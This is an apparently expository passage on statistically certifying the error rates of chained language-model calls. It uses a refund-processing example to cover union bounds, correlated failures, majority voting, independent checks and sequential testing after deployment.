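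With three or more calls, the product of the success rates can in principle overstate the chance that all of them succeed, even if every pair of calls is positively correlated. The general formula uses the covariance between each call's success and the joint success of all later calls. Failures can also be negatively correlated, for example if call 1 fails on very short emails and call 2 on very long ones. The union bound holds in all these cases, so it is the one to use in a certificate.

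### What the next call receives

Adding up the failure rates is valid only if each rate applies to the inputs that the call receives inside the chain. The failures can be counted exactly by assigning each failed email to the first call that failed on it:

P(chain fails) = P(1 fails) + P(1 succeeds, 2 fails) + P(1 and 2 succeed, 3 fails)

Call 2 therefore adds to the total only when it fails on emails that call 1 labelled correctly. If call 1 passes on a complaint as a refund request, the chain has already failed on that email, so call 2's output doesn't change the total.

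Assume–guarantee reasoning uses this fact. As in design by contract, the guarantee (postcondition) of one call must imply the assumption (precondition) of the next. The shop can then test each call separately, on inputs that satisfy its assumption.

Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions for connecting agent A to agent B:

1. The type of A's output is one that B accepts.
2. A's postcondition, together with a stated condition on the handoff, implies B's precondition.
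3. A may not do anything that B's rules prohibit.
4. If A has broken a soft rule and recovered, the resulting state still satisfies B's precondition.

These conditions are enough if every guarantee is certain. For guarantees that hold with some probability, Bhardwaj and colleagues add an independence condition, which is that once the handoff is sound, B's chance of success doesn't depend on whether A met its contract. The chain then succeeds with probability at least p_A × p_B × p_h, where p_h is the probability that the handoff is sound given that A met its contract. If the probability is 99% for each agent and 99.5% for the handoff, the bound is 97.5%.

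Even when one call's guarantee exactly matches the next call's assumption, the next call's measured failure rate may not hold in the chain, because a failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose call 3 fails on 0.1% of ordinary claims and on 5% of claims that arrive on the last day of the return period. Last-day claims make up 2% of the shop's test set, so the measured failure rate is 0.2%. If they make up 20% of what call 2 delivers, the failure rate in the chain is 1.08%, even though every input satisfies call 3's precondition.

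The profile in the certificate must therefore match the one the earlier calls produce. The simplest way to do this is to run real emails through calls 1 and 2, keep the correct outputs, and use them as test inputs for call 3. If call 1 or call 2 later changes, the failure rate of call 3 can rise by at most the share of its inputs that changed.

Ordinary code can enforce the part of a handoff that has an exact definition. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, uses the proof checker Lean for this. The model proposes an action, and a small program runs it only if Lean can verify the action's preconditions and postconditions. In a test with a sandboxed file system, this program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the experimenters had planted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. It fell short of Koomullil's target of 95% because the written conditions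 did not cover some of the attacks. It blocked no harmless actions.

Such a proof applies to the computation around the model. Koomullil states that the certificates still depend on named judgements by models or people, such as whether a document supports a claim. So the shop would still need an error rate for call 2.

### A proposal for three certified layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that every safe agent needs a chain of this kind. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot starts, the first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules of the home. The second layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under current conditions. The third controls the robot's speed and force while it moves. Each layer's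 guarantee provides the assumption for the next layer.

The argument for three layers is that the information needed for each check becomes available at a different time. Before the start, we can't know whether a corridor will be blocked, and even after checking the corridor we can't know how the robot will move through it. This is a good reason to check each property as soon as the necessary information exists. The refund shop can do the same by comparing the amount claimed with the order record after call 2 and before call 3.

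The claim that three layers are the minimum is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues prove that any design with fewer layers either misses one of their requirements or "implicitly" contains three stages. The second option makes the claim hard to refute, because any successful two-layer design can be counted as a three-layer one. The requirements also come from machines that move. A refund chain has no motion to control, so its number of stages depends on when emails, order records and payment results become available.

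Their paper includes no experiments, but it illustrates the arithmetic with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for three layers. The union bound gives a lower bound of 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77 for the whole system. To raise this bound, they add the probability that both layers in a pair fail, which they set at 0.02 for each of the three pairs. They call the result, 0.83, a lower bound, but it can't be one because their exact calculation from the same numbers gives a smaller value, 0.826.

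The mistake is in the inclusion–exclusion formula:

P(all succeed) = 1 − (sum of single failures) + (sum of pairwise co-failures) − (triple co-failure)

Leaving out the last term gives an upper bound. A valid floor requires subtracting the largest possible triple co-failure, which can't exceed the smallest pairwise one, so the floor is 0.83 − 0.02 = 0.81.

Bensalem and colleagues also multiply conditional success rates, 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, and get 0.857. They describe this value as exact too, but it differs from their other exact value for the same system, so the two can't both be right. The 0.94 is the second layer's success rate when the first has succeeded. It fits the individual rates only if the two layers fail together on 4.3% of tasks, while the other calculation assumes 2%. The researchers do say that their figures are illustrative and that the bounds are a target for certification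 "rather than deployable certificates".

They are too pessimistic about estimating such conditional rates. They argue that standard sampling theory doesn't apply because each step of an agent depends on the steps before it. That dependence would matter if a tester counted every step as a separate trial. But if each trial is a complete run on a freshly drawn task, the runs are independent even when the steps within them aren't. The tester can then take the runs in which the first layer succeeded, count how often the second one failed, and use the ordinary binomial bound.

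### Testing the parts or the whole

Suppose the shop wants to certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% for the refund chain, with 95% confidence. It can run 2,995 fresh emails through the whole chain without a failure. Alternatively, it can certify the three calls separately and add up the bounds. Each call then gets a third of the permitted 0.1% and a third of the permitted 5%, and needs

ln(0.05/3) / ln(1 − 0.001/3) ≈ 12,300 clean tests,

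or about 36,800 for all three. The lower limit triples the number of tests per call, and the higher confidence adds another 37%. If the shop ran the same 12,300 emails through all three calls in sequence, it would have 12,300 clean end-to-end tests, enough for a direct bound of 0.024%.

Much of this extra work produces separate certificates that the shop may not need. Suppose it tests each call on its own independent sample of n inputs. The probability that all three samples are clean is

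(1 − p₁)ⁿ (1 − p₂)ⁿ (1 − p₃)ⁿ ≤ e^(−n(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)).

If the three rates add up to more than 0.1%, this probability is below 5% once n reaches about 3,000. So 3,000 clean tests per call are enough to bound the sum, no matter which call causes most of the failures. The shop can't then claim a limit of 0.033% for call 2 alone, or add such a figure to the bounds for a different chain.

For a single chain, testing the parts never takes fewer tests than testing the whole, so component certificates need some other justification. Any call with a limit below 0.1% needs more than 2,995 clean tests, and even the combined calculation needs 3,000 for each call.

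One is that a certificate for call 2 can be reused in every chain that sends call 2 inputs from the same profile. But certifying six calls separately takes about 74,000 tests, about as many as it takes to test 25 different three-call chains end to end, so the shop would save tests only if it had more than about 25 such chains.

The choice between testing the whole chain and testing call 2 alone depends on how much human work each test takes. To grade the whole chain, a person may have to read the email, look up the order and work out the right decision. At two minutes each, 2,995 tests take about 100 hours. The shop can test call 2 alone on generated emails and grade the outputs with code, so 12,300 tests take no human work. If the supplier updates the model behind call 2 every few months, the shop will prefer to test call 2 alone, provided that the generated emails resemble the real ones.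 The shop still needs some end-to-end tests to check that the updated model's outputs haven't changed what call 3 receives.

Component tests also show which call went wrong, while an end-to-end test shows only that some call did. If the shop stores every intermediate output and has a failure criterion for each call, it can find the first error by checking the outputs in order. Language models asked to find the first error afterwards do less well on long tasks. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models as graders of tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of runs, the graders' accuracy at finding the first error fell more than their accuracy at judging individual steps.

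### Bounds from measured joint success

When calls fail often, the union bound may be useless. For four calls that each fail 25% of the time, it allows a chain that never works. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring how often groups of components succeed on the same task. For three calls, their method has four steps:

1. List the eight possible patterns of success and failure, and assign each an unknown probability. The eight probabilities add up to 1.
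2. Measure how often each call succeeds and how often each pair succeeds on the same input. Each of these measurements estimates the sum of some of the eight probabilities.
3. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for every measurement, wide enough that all the intervals contain their true values with 95% confidence. Together the intervals form a box.
4. Among all sets of eight probabilities that fit inside the box, find the one in which the three calls succeed together least often. Its value is the certified floor.

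All the conditions in step 4 are sums of the unknowns, so a linear program, a standard method of optimisation, can find the exact minimum. If the box contains the true values, the true distribution is one of the candidates, so the floor can't be higher than the true reliability. The method therefore assumes nothing about how failures are related, only that the tasks are independent draws from one profile.

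Knowing how often pairs of calls succeed together narrows the possible range for the whole chain, as an example without sampling error shows. Suppose each of three calls succeeds on 90% of emails. With only this information, all three could succeed together on anywhere from 70% to 90% of emails. Now suppose each pair succeeds together on 85%. Of the 90% on which call 1 succeeds, call 2 fails on 5 percentage points, and so does call 3. Even if those failures never overlap, all three calls succeed on at least 80% of emails. All three can't succeed together more often than any pair does, so the range is now 80–85%.

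Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four components on 717 tasks. All four succeeded together on a share of 0.5328.

| | Single and pairwise success rates | Triple success rates added |
|---|---|---|
| Number of measured rates | 10 | 14 |
| Possible range if the measurements were exact | 0.5077–0.5565 | 0.5272–0.5342 |
| Certified floor with 95% confidence | 0.2455 | 0.4116 |

With the triples included, almost no uncertainty about dependence remains, since exact measurements would leave a range only 0.7 percentage points wide. The floor is still 12 points below the observed rate because each of the 14 measurements has sampling error and the method allows for the worst combination of these errors. Adding measurements can even lower the floor, since every interval must then be wider. Fixing the interval width in advance for the largest set of measurements prevents this, but it slightly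 lowers the floor for ten measurements, to 0.2357.

These results demonstrate the calculation, but it wasn't necessary for this data set. The four components were workers that ran the same model in parallel, not the steps of a chain. All four had attempted the same 717 tasks, so one can count the 382 on which they all succeeded and get an exact binomial bound of about 0.50. The direct bound is also better at low error rates. If all three calls in the refund chain succeed on the same 3,000 emails, the direct bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, while the linear program with singles and pairs gives 0.27%.

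The method is useful when nobody has run the whole chain. The shop might have tested calls 1 and 2 together in one program and calls 2 and 3 in another, on the same kind of mail. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software uses the linear program by default and switches to the direct count only if the user states that the system ran end to end, because the recorded results can't show whether it did.

### Why a fitted model of dependence can fail

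Engineers often estimate dependence with a model instead. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, assumes that a single hidden quantity, such as task difficulty, raises or lowers every component's chance of failure. Engineers fit the copula to the individual and pairwise success rates, then use it to calculate how often all components succeed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Three components each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The fitted model gives a 39.2% probability that all three succeed. But another distribution with exactly the same single and pairwise rates gives only 33.0%, so no amount of single and pairwise data can distinguish the two.

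They simulated tests on both distributions, 200 times for each sample size, and counted how often the fitted model's 95% lower bound was at or below the true value.

| Tasks per test | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

When the fitted model was wrong, more data made its bound worse, because the interval shrank towards the model's value of 39.2% and soon lay entirely above the true 33.0%. The floor from the linear program was valid in all 1,600 simulated tests. An earlier version of the paper reported this failure in simulations where the fitted model was right, but Bhardwaj and colleagues corrected this because the bound works as intended in that case.

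The experiment shows that a good fit to pairwise data is no evidence for an estimate of how often all the calls succeed. It doesn't show that real calls behave like the second distribution, which was chosen as the worst one compatible with the pairwise data. With three calls, the shop can avoid the problem by counting how often all three succeed.

### One threshold for the whole chain

Abstention also becomes harder in a chain. If the shop calibrates a conformal threshold for each of three calls at 90%, and their misses are independent, all three sets contain the right answer only 72.9% of the time. Splitting the permitted 10% among the calls restores the guarantee but ignores the overlap between their misses. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) instead calibrates one threshold for the whole chain. Each call gets a score that is higher the worse the correct answer fits its output. For each labelled input,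 the method keeps only the highest of these scores, then sets the threshold from the maximum scores by ordinary split conformal prediction. All the scores are below the threshold exactly when the highest one is, so all the sets contain the right answer with probability at least 90%.

Kotte tested this on a three-stage pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to an encyclopedia and assigns each a type. The stages were smaller, older language models built for such tasks, not calls to a chatbot-style model. He used 1,000 calibration texts, 500 test texts and a target of 90%. He reports that the maximum-score method covered all three stages on 96.4% of texts, compared with 93.4% when the permitted error was split equally and 86.5% when each stage was calibrated separately.

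The coverage percentages measure how often the pipeline was confident enough at every stage for its output to pass the threshold, not how often its answers were correct. This is because the scores in the experiment use the model's confidence in its own prediction, not the fit of the correct answer. Kotte acknowledges in an appendix that the method concerns the chosen acceptance rule and doesn't make a wrong output right. With thresholds calibrated on news text, the method accepted 100% of outputs on Twitter posts. Kotte presents this as robustness, but accepting every output on unfamiliar text doesn't show that the method is reliable.

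The results don't match the theorem well either. For scores without ties, coverage should average between 90% and 90.1%, but it was 96.4%. With a target of 80%, it was only 76.6%. In one of Kotte's own checks, with a target of 90%, the first stage alone reached 86.0% on the test texts, but averaged 90.2% when he mixed the calibration and test texts and split them again at random. The two sets of texts probably weren't exchangeable. If so, the 86.5% for separate calibration may be due more to the difference between the sets than to errors that add up across stages.

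Using the maximum is still sound. The shop can treat the refund chain as a single component and score it by the lowest confidence among its three calls. It then chooses a threshold with Learn then Test, counting an error whenever the final decision on an answered email is wrong. This gives a 95% bound on the error rate among answered emails, and only the final decisions need labels. But the confidences need a common scale. If call 3 always has lower confidence than the others, it will determine nearly every refusal, and errors in calls 1 and 2 will go undetected.

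### Long tasks

An agent may make a hundred calls for one task, and an error rate measured over the first few may not hold for the rest. At a constant error rate of 0.5% per call, the chance of completing 100 calls without an error would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. If the rate instead rises steadily from 0.5% at the first call to 1.5% at the last, the chance is about 37%.

Some evidence suggests that the rate does rise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports experiments on tasks with many turns, in which researchers inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness. A longer record also reduced accuracy by itself, though larger models did better in this respect. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer had stable accuracy at turn 100 however many errors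 the record contained.

The two causes have different consequences for a chain in which every step must succeed. When one mistake makes later ones more likely, the chain has already failed by the time they occur, so they don't lower its success rate. But they raise the average error rate at late steps, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimates the chain's success rate. A decline caused by length alone is more serious, because it also affects runs with no mistakes so far. To extrapolate, a tester therefore needs the error rate at each step among runs with no earlier error.

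Accuracy on whole tasks isn't enough to determine whether the error rate per step has changed. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compared arithmetic procedures of different lengths and found that average accuracy across models was about 43 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with 5. A constant error rate of 0.65% per step would produce the same difference, with 96.8% of the short procedures and 53.8% of the long ones correct. The models almost never corrected a wrong first answer later in the same reply, so a tester can't count on them to fix their own errors.

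The refund chain is less exposed to these effects than a long conversation, because call 3 receives the extracted values and the order record, not everything the earlier calls wrote. For an agent that keeps its whole history, the union bound still holds if each step's error rate is measured on runs that reached that step. The same runs also give the end-to-end failure rate, which requires one bound instead of a hundred.

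## How far do repeated calls and checkers lower the error rate?

Each call that must succeed makes a chain less reliable, but extra calls can serve as backups. The shop can run call 2 several times on the same email and compare the answers, or have another model check them. If the runs and checks fail independently, a few extra calls make errors very rare.

### Repetition with a grader

Suppose call 2 reads one blurred receipt correctly on 60% of its runs. If the shop runs it ten times, starting afresh each time, all ten readings are wrong with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, turn this calculation into a guarantee for a single fixed input with an unambiguous correct answer. If one run is correct with probability c, and c is above zero, then N independent runs are all wrong with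 probability (1 − c)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as N grows.

This shows only that a correct answer is probably somewhere among the ten. Picking one at random is no better than running the call once, so a grader has to find it. Let u be the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer and v the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The grader then rejects all N answers with probability

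[ 1 − cu − (1 − c)v ]ᴺ.

Rautenberg and Schippkus call this the pipeline's failure rate, but it is really a rate of abstention. A grader that accepted everything would bring it to zero without making any answer more reliable. The error rate among accepted answers is

(1 − c)v / [ cu + (1 − c)v ].

N doesn't appear in this formula, so extra runs of call 2 reduce abstentions but not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. To lower that share, the grader has to vote as well. An answer that passes a first check goes through K more checks, and the program keeps it only if most of them accept it. With U and V as the probabilities that the majority accepts a correct and a wrong answer, the share becomes

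(1 − c)v·V / [ cu·U + (1 − c)v·V ].

If the grader is better than chance, meaning u > ½ and v < ½, then V is at most exp(−2K(½ − v)²). The share of wrong answers therefore also shrinks exponentially as K grows.

In the experiments, a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had to return the word at a given position in a sentence, such as the sixth. It was right on 46%, 33% and 59% of runs in the three tasks. A program simulated the grader by reversing the true verdict at random on 25% of checks. For the first task, the formulas give 28% wrong answers after a single check and 0.5% after 17 further votes, and the measured rates followed the predicted curves. Because the simulated grader's votes were independent by construction, the experiment confirms the arithmetic but does not show that a real model's repeated verdicts are independent.

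### Voting through a million steps

Without a grader, the program can take the answer that most runs give. If each run is right 90% of the time on some input, a majority of three runs is wrong 2.8% of the time, a majority of five 0.9%, and a majority of nine 0.09%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a form of voting to complete a task in which one wrong step would have counted as failure.

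The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs on 0.1% of moves would make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average. The researchers' system, MAKER, uses a separate call for each move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position.

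For each move, MAKER collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. The least favourable case is a single rival that receives all the wrong votes. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the rival k ahead, and the original is (c/(1 − c))ᵏ times as likely, because it contains k more right votes than wrong ones. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so the correct answer wins with probability

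1 / [ 1 + ((1 − c)/c)ᵏ ].

"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" samples answers to each step of a puzzle until one answer leads by k votes. If each vote is independently right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree, the winning answer is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The chance of completing all s steps is this number raised to the power s. The puzzle, Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, takes 1,048,575 steps. If each vote is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. With 90% accuracy per vote, k = 8 would give a 98% chance. For a fixed accuracy per vote and a fixed target chance of success, the required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

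Limiting each call to one move is essential. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a reply containing 1,000 moves would be entirely correct only 37% of the time. The number of replies needed to build a lead grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

MAKER also discards any reply that breaks the required format or is longer than 750 tokens, and asks again. Accuracy dropped to about 90% once replies exceeded roughly 700 tokens, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. These replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The more important effect was to reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

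With gpt-4.1-mini and k = 3, MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move. This is only one trial of the whole task, so the 95% confidence upper bound on the task's failure rate is still 95%. The run is much stronger evidence about the error rate of single steps, but only for steps like those in this puzzle.

Several features of the puzzle made it suitable for voting. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model only had to apply it to the current position and previous move. Every step had one correct answer, so a program could compare answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues also knew every correct answer in advance, so they could measure c and choose k before the full run. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. In preliminary tests on multiplication, where the model had to split up the task itself, voting raised the success rate to 100% for five-digit numbers and 95%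 for six-digit ones.

However, some steps were harder than others. Before the full run, the researchers tested 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. By the rule of three, the whole puzzle could still contain up to about 300 steps that would. One step in the full run needed 18 votes. In the wrong replies shown, the model read a list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk on a peg when the top disk was disk 2, and proposed moving disk 13 there. It recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the wrong votes were split between two answers, and the correct answer eventually won.

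### Errors that persist from run to run

Suppose call 2 reads another receipt as €19, which is correct, on 40% of its runs, and as €190 on the other 60%. Voting makes the result worse:

| Number of votes | Chance that the majority is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | about 2% |

If the wrong readings were scattered over many different amounts, €19 would still be the most common answer and would usually win with enough votes. As in the arithmetic templates, voting leaves only the persistent errors. If one of the puzzle's million steps had been like this receipt, MAKER's chance of success would have been at most 23%, and raising k from 3 to 10 would have lowered it to below 2%.

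The runs on this receipt are independent, since each has a 40% chance of being right whatever the others return. The dependence appears only when we average over many emails. For two runs on the same randomly drawn email,

P(both fail) = E[ P(failure | x)² ] = p² + Var[ P(failure | x) ].

Suppose two email sorters each fail on 1% of emails. Sorter A fails at random, with the same 1% chance on every email, so two runs both fail on only 0.01% of emails. Sorter B always fails on the same emails, so a second run fails on the same 1% as the first. Rautenberg and Schippkus's guarantee applies to each input separately, and it doesn't cover inputs on which the call is never right.

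A typical class contains both kinds of email. Suppose call 2 is right on 97% of runs for most emails, but 2% of emails are like the receipt above. A single run then fails on 4.1% of the mail, and a majority vote of five runs fails on 1.4%. With more votes, the failure rate rises again toward 2%, reaching 1.7% at 25 votes. In general, as votes are added, the error rate approaches the share of inputs on which the model's most common answer is wrong. When failures are concentrated on a few inputs, most of the errors may come from inputs of this kind.

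Votes by a grader have the same limit. If each vote has an independent 25% chance of accepting any wrong answer, a majority of 17 votes accepts only 1.2% of wrong answers. But if the grader always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a quarter of them, and always rejects the rest, the majority still accepts 25%. The average acceptance rate for a single vote is 25% in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether voting will help.

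### N-version programming

To avoid shared mistakes, engineers using N-version programming have several teams independently write a program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether such programs fail independently. They found that the programs often failed on the same inputs, because the teams had read ambiguous passages in the specification the same way and made similar design choices.

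Language models make it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They counted a solution as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. A majority vote of five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the versions came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Even versions that failed on different tests often contained the same fault.

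The calculation for independent failures assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard, which is unlikely, although the measurements of shared failures do separate ordinary tests from edge cases. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from a few hard tests rather than from similar reasoning by the models, though the effect is the same for someone relying on the vote.

### The co-failure experiment

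Bhardwaj and colleagues varied how much two agents had in common and measured how often both failed on the same task. In their main experiment, one agent handed its result to another in 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code graded both agents. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from a different company, with 6,000 tasks per condition.

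| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | about 784 |
| ministral-8b, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | about 131 |
| gemma-3-12b-it, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | about 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two agents fail independently. When both agents ran the same model, the second failed on 92% of the tasks the first had failed and on 1.4% of the others.

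Using a different model weakened this link significantly, but less than one might think from the odds ratios. The Gemma agent still failed on 87% of the tasks that the first agent had failed. If the shop used it as a backup, it would complete about one in eight of those failed tasks, compared with one in twelve for a second copy of the same model.

Choosing a model from a different company brought no consistent further gain. The odds ratios for ministral and Gemma did not differ significantly in the main experiment. The share of failed tasks on which both agents failed was lower for ministral (74%) than for Gemma (79%), but this was because ministral is the weaker model and failed alone on many tasks, which makes the overlap look smaller. The experiment used only one model from each company, so it can't show whether changing companies helps in general.

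In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad input. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested agents working separately on the same task, and found the same pattern. Two copies of mistral-small-24b both failed on 83–85% of the tasks on which at least one of them failed. All three conditions of that test included this pair, and its results did not change significantly between them, which makes it less likely that something other than the choice of model caused the differences elsewhere.

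The work is a preprint, and its failure rates of 37% to 51% are far above those that a certificate targets. The rates were closer to those targets in an additional test of 1,901 tasks, where the first agent, grok-4.5, failed on 1.7% and the second on 5.9%. The second agent failed every time the first did, so both failed on 1.7% of tasks, about 17 times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. But the first agent handed its work to the second, so bad input may explain much of the overlap. The models in all these comparisons also differ in ability, so it is hard to separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better or worse one.

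Correlation between the failures of a call and its backup matters more as failure rates fall. Suppose two calls each fail on 0.1% of emails. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one email in a million. If a tenth of each call's failures also affect the other, both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The shop would need about three million emails without a joint failure to show the one-in-a-million rate by testing, so if it assumes independence, it is claiming a rate it could never check.

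### Errors that different models share

How much a vote helps also depends on how often models that are wrong give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using public results from two leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

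Call 1 also chooses among four labels. Suppose the shop runs two models on every email and sends the email to a person when the labels differ. At the 60% rate, the models would give the same wrong label to three out of five emails that both mislabel, so those emails would not reach a person.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even across companies and architectures, so replacing two weak models with two strong ones may lower the error rate but make the remaining errors more alike. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. The researchers also found that a model used as a grader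 overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also give.

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, since almost every model tends to pick certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how likely models were to pick each wrong answer. They then asked whether one could predict which pairs of models share errors without testing them on the task. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. If two texts share many patterns, the compressed pair takes up little more space than one compressed text alone. They adjusted this measure for how often each character occurs, so that it mainly reflected the order of the characters.

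Pairs of models whose replies had less in common by this measure shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning. The relationship is weak, and even the fifth of pairs that differed most shared errors more often than expected by chance. The shop could use such a measure to choose which models to test together, but it would still need to run the test.

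A majority vote can be less accurate than its best model if the other models are weak, even when their errors are independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Suppose the best model votes with two others that are only as accurate as the weakest, and all three err independently. Their majority would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Giving stronger models more weight would avoid this loss but would not remove errors that the models share.

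### Checks that add independent evidence

A check helps most when its mistakes have a different cause from those of the component it checks. Ordinary code doesn't misread a blurred receipt the way a model does, because it compares the output with a record or a rule. In the difficult Towers of Hanoi step, for example, both wrong answers put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which the rules forbid. MAKER's format check confirmed that all 20 disks were present, but not that the move was legal. A few lines of code could have rejected both answers without having to outvote them.

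For the refund chain and similar programs, the following checks provide evidence that another vote can't:

| Check | Example | Errors it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type or format | The amount is a number with two decimals | A wrong amount in the right format |
| Range | The amount is no higher than the order total | A wrong amount below the total |
| Database lookup | The order number belongs to the sender's account | The wrong one of the customer's own orders |
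| Executable test | A generated program returns the known result | Inputs that no test covers |

These checks still depend on the source of their reference values. If a model writes both a program and its tests from an ambiguous specification, both may contain the same misreading. The expected results should come from a person, an existing system or an independent calculation. Lookups also miss some errors. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal provisions that models cited were correct, and the rest were either wrong or nonexistent. A search of the statute book would catch the nonexistent provisions, but not a real provision that is irrelevant to the question.

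Suppose call 2 makes 200 errors in 10,000 emails. In 120 of them, the order number doesn't belong to the customer, and in 50 others the amount exceeds the order total. A lookup catches the first group and a range check catches the second, leaving 30 errors, or 0.3% of the emails. Running the same checks again would not find any more. The next check should target those 30, for example by asking customers with several recent orders to confirm which one they mean.

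To certify the result, the shop can treat the call, its repetitions, the vote and the checks as one component, fix all their settings, and test that component on fresh emails. It then doesn't need to estimate how strongly the votes and checks depend on each other. A 0.1% bound on wrong answers that the program acts on requires the usual 2,995 clean tests. With five votes per email, those tests take about 15,000 model runs, but the shop grades only 2,995 results.

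## How can a bound be checked continuously after deployment?

So far, the shop has fixed the size of every test in advance. Once call 1 is live, new labelled emails arrive every day. If a manager watches the results and announces a certificate when they look good, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Stopping at a good moment

Suppose call 1's true error rate is just above 1%, so a 1% certificate would be false. If the manager tests 299 emails and allows no failures, she would issue that certificate about 5% of the time. If a failure turns up, she extends the test to 473 emails and allows one failure, then to 628 with two, and then to 773 with three. Each plan is valid by itself, but a manager who tries all four in turn issues a false certificate about 11% of the time. If she keeps extending the test without limit, the probability approaches 100%.

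*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulates the same mistake with six equally good models, so any claim that one outranks another is false. Standard tests produced false claims in 3–4% of runs with a single planned look at the results, and in 30–51% of runs with 200 looks. A test designed for repeated looks produced false claims in 1.6% of runs with 200 looks.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a test that allows a look after every result. The shop names an error rate p₀ that it wants to rule out and a lower rate p₁ that it hopes for. After n emails with k failures, it calculates how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

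R = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 0.1%, every correct label multiplies R by about 1.009 and every failure divides it by 10. The shop certifies the component when R reaches an upper threshold, gives up when R falls to a lower one, and otherwise keeps testing. If the shop accepts a 5% chance of certifying a component with a 1% error rate and a 20% chance of giving up on one with a 0.1% error rate, the upper threshold is about 16 and the lower about 0.21.

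The 5% figure holds only if the manager follows this rule. If the manager continues after R has fallen below 0.21, the chance of a false certificate rises to about 6%.

### Betting against a high error rate

An anytime-valid test keeps its error probability under control however often people look and whenever they stop. It works like a bet against the claim that the error rate is at or above the bound b. A player starts with €1 and bets, before each email, that call 1 will label it correctly. The odds are fair if the error rate is exactly b and unfavourable to her if it is higher. Her wealth after email i is

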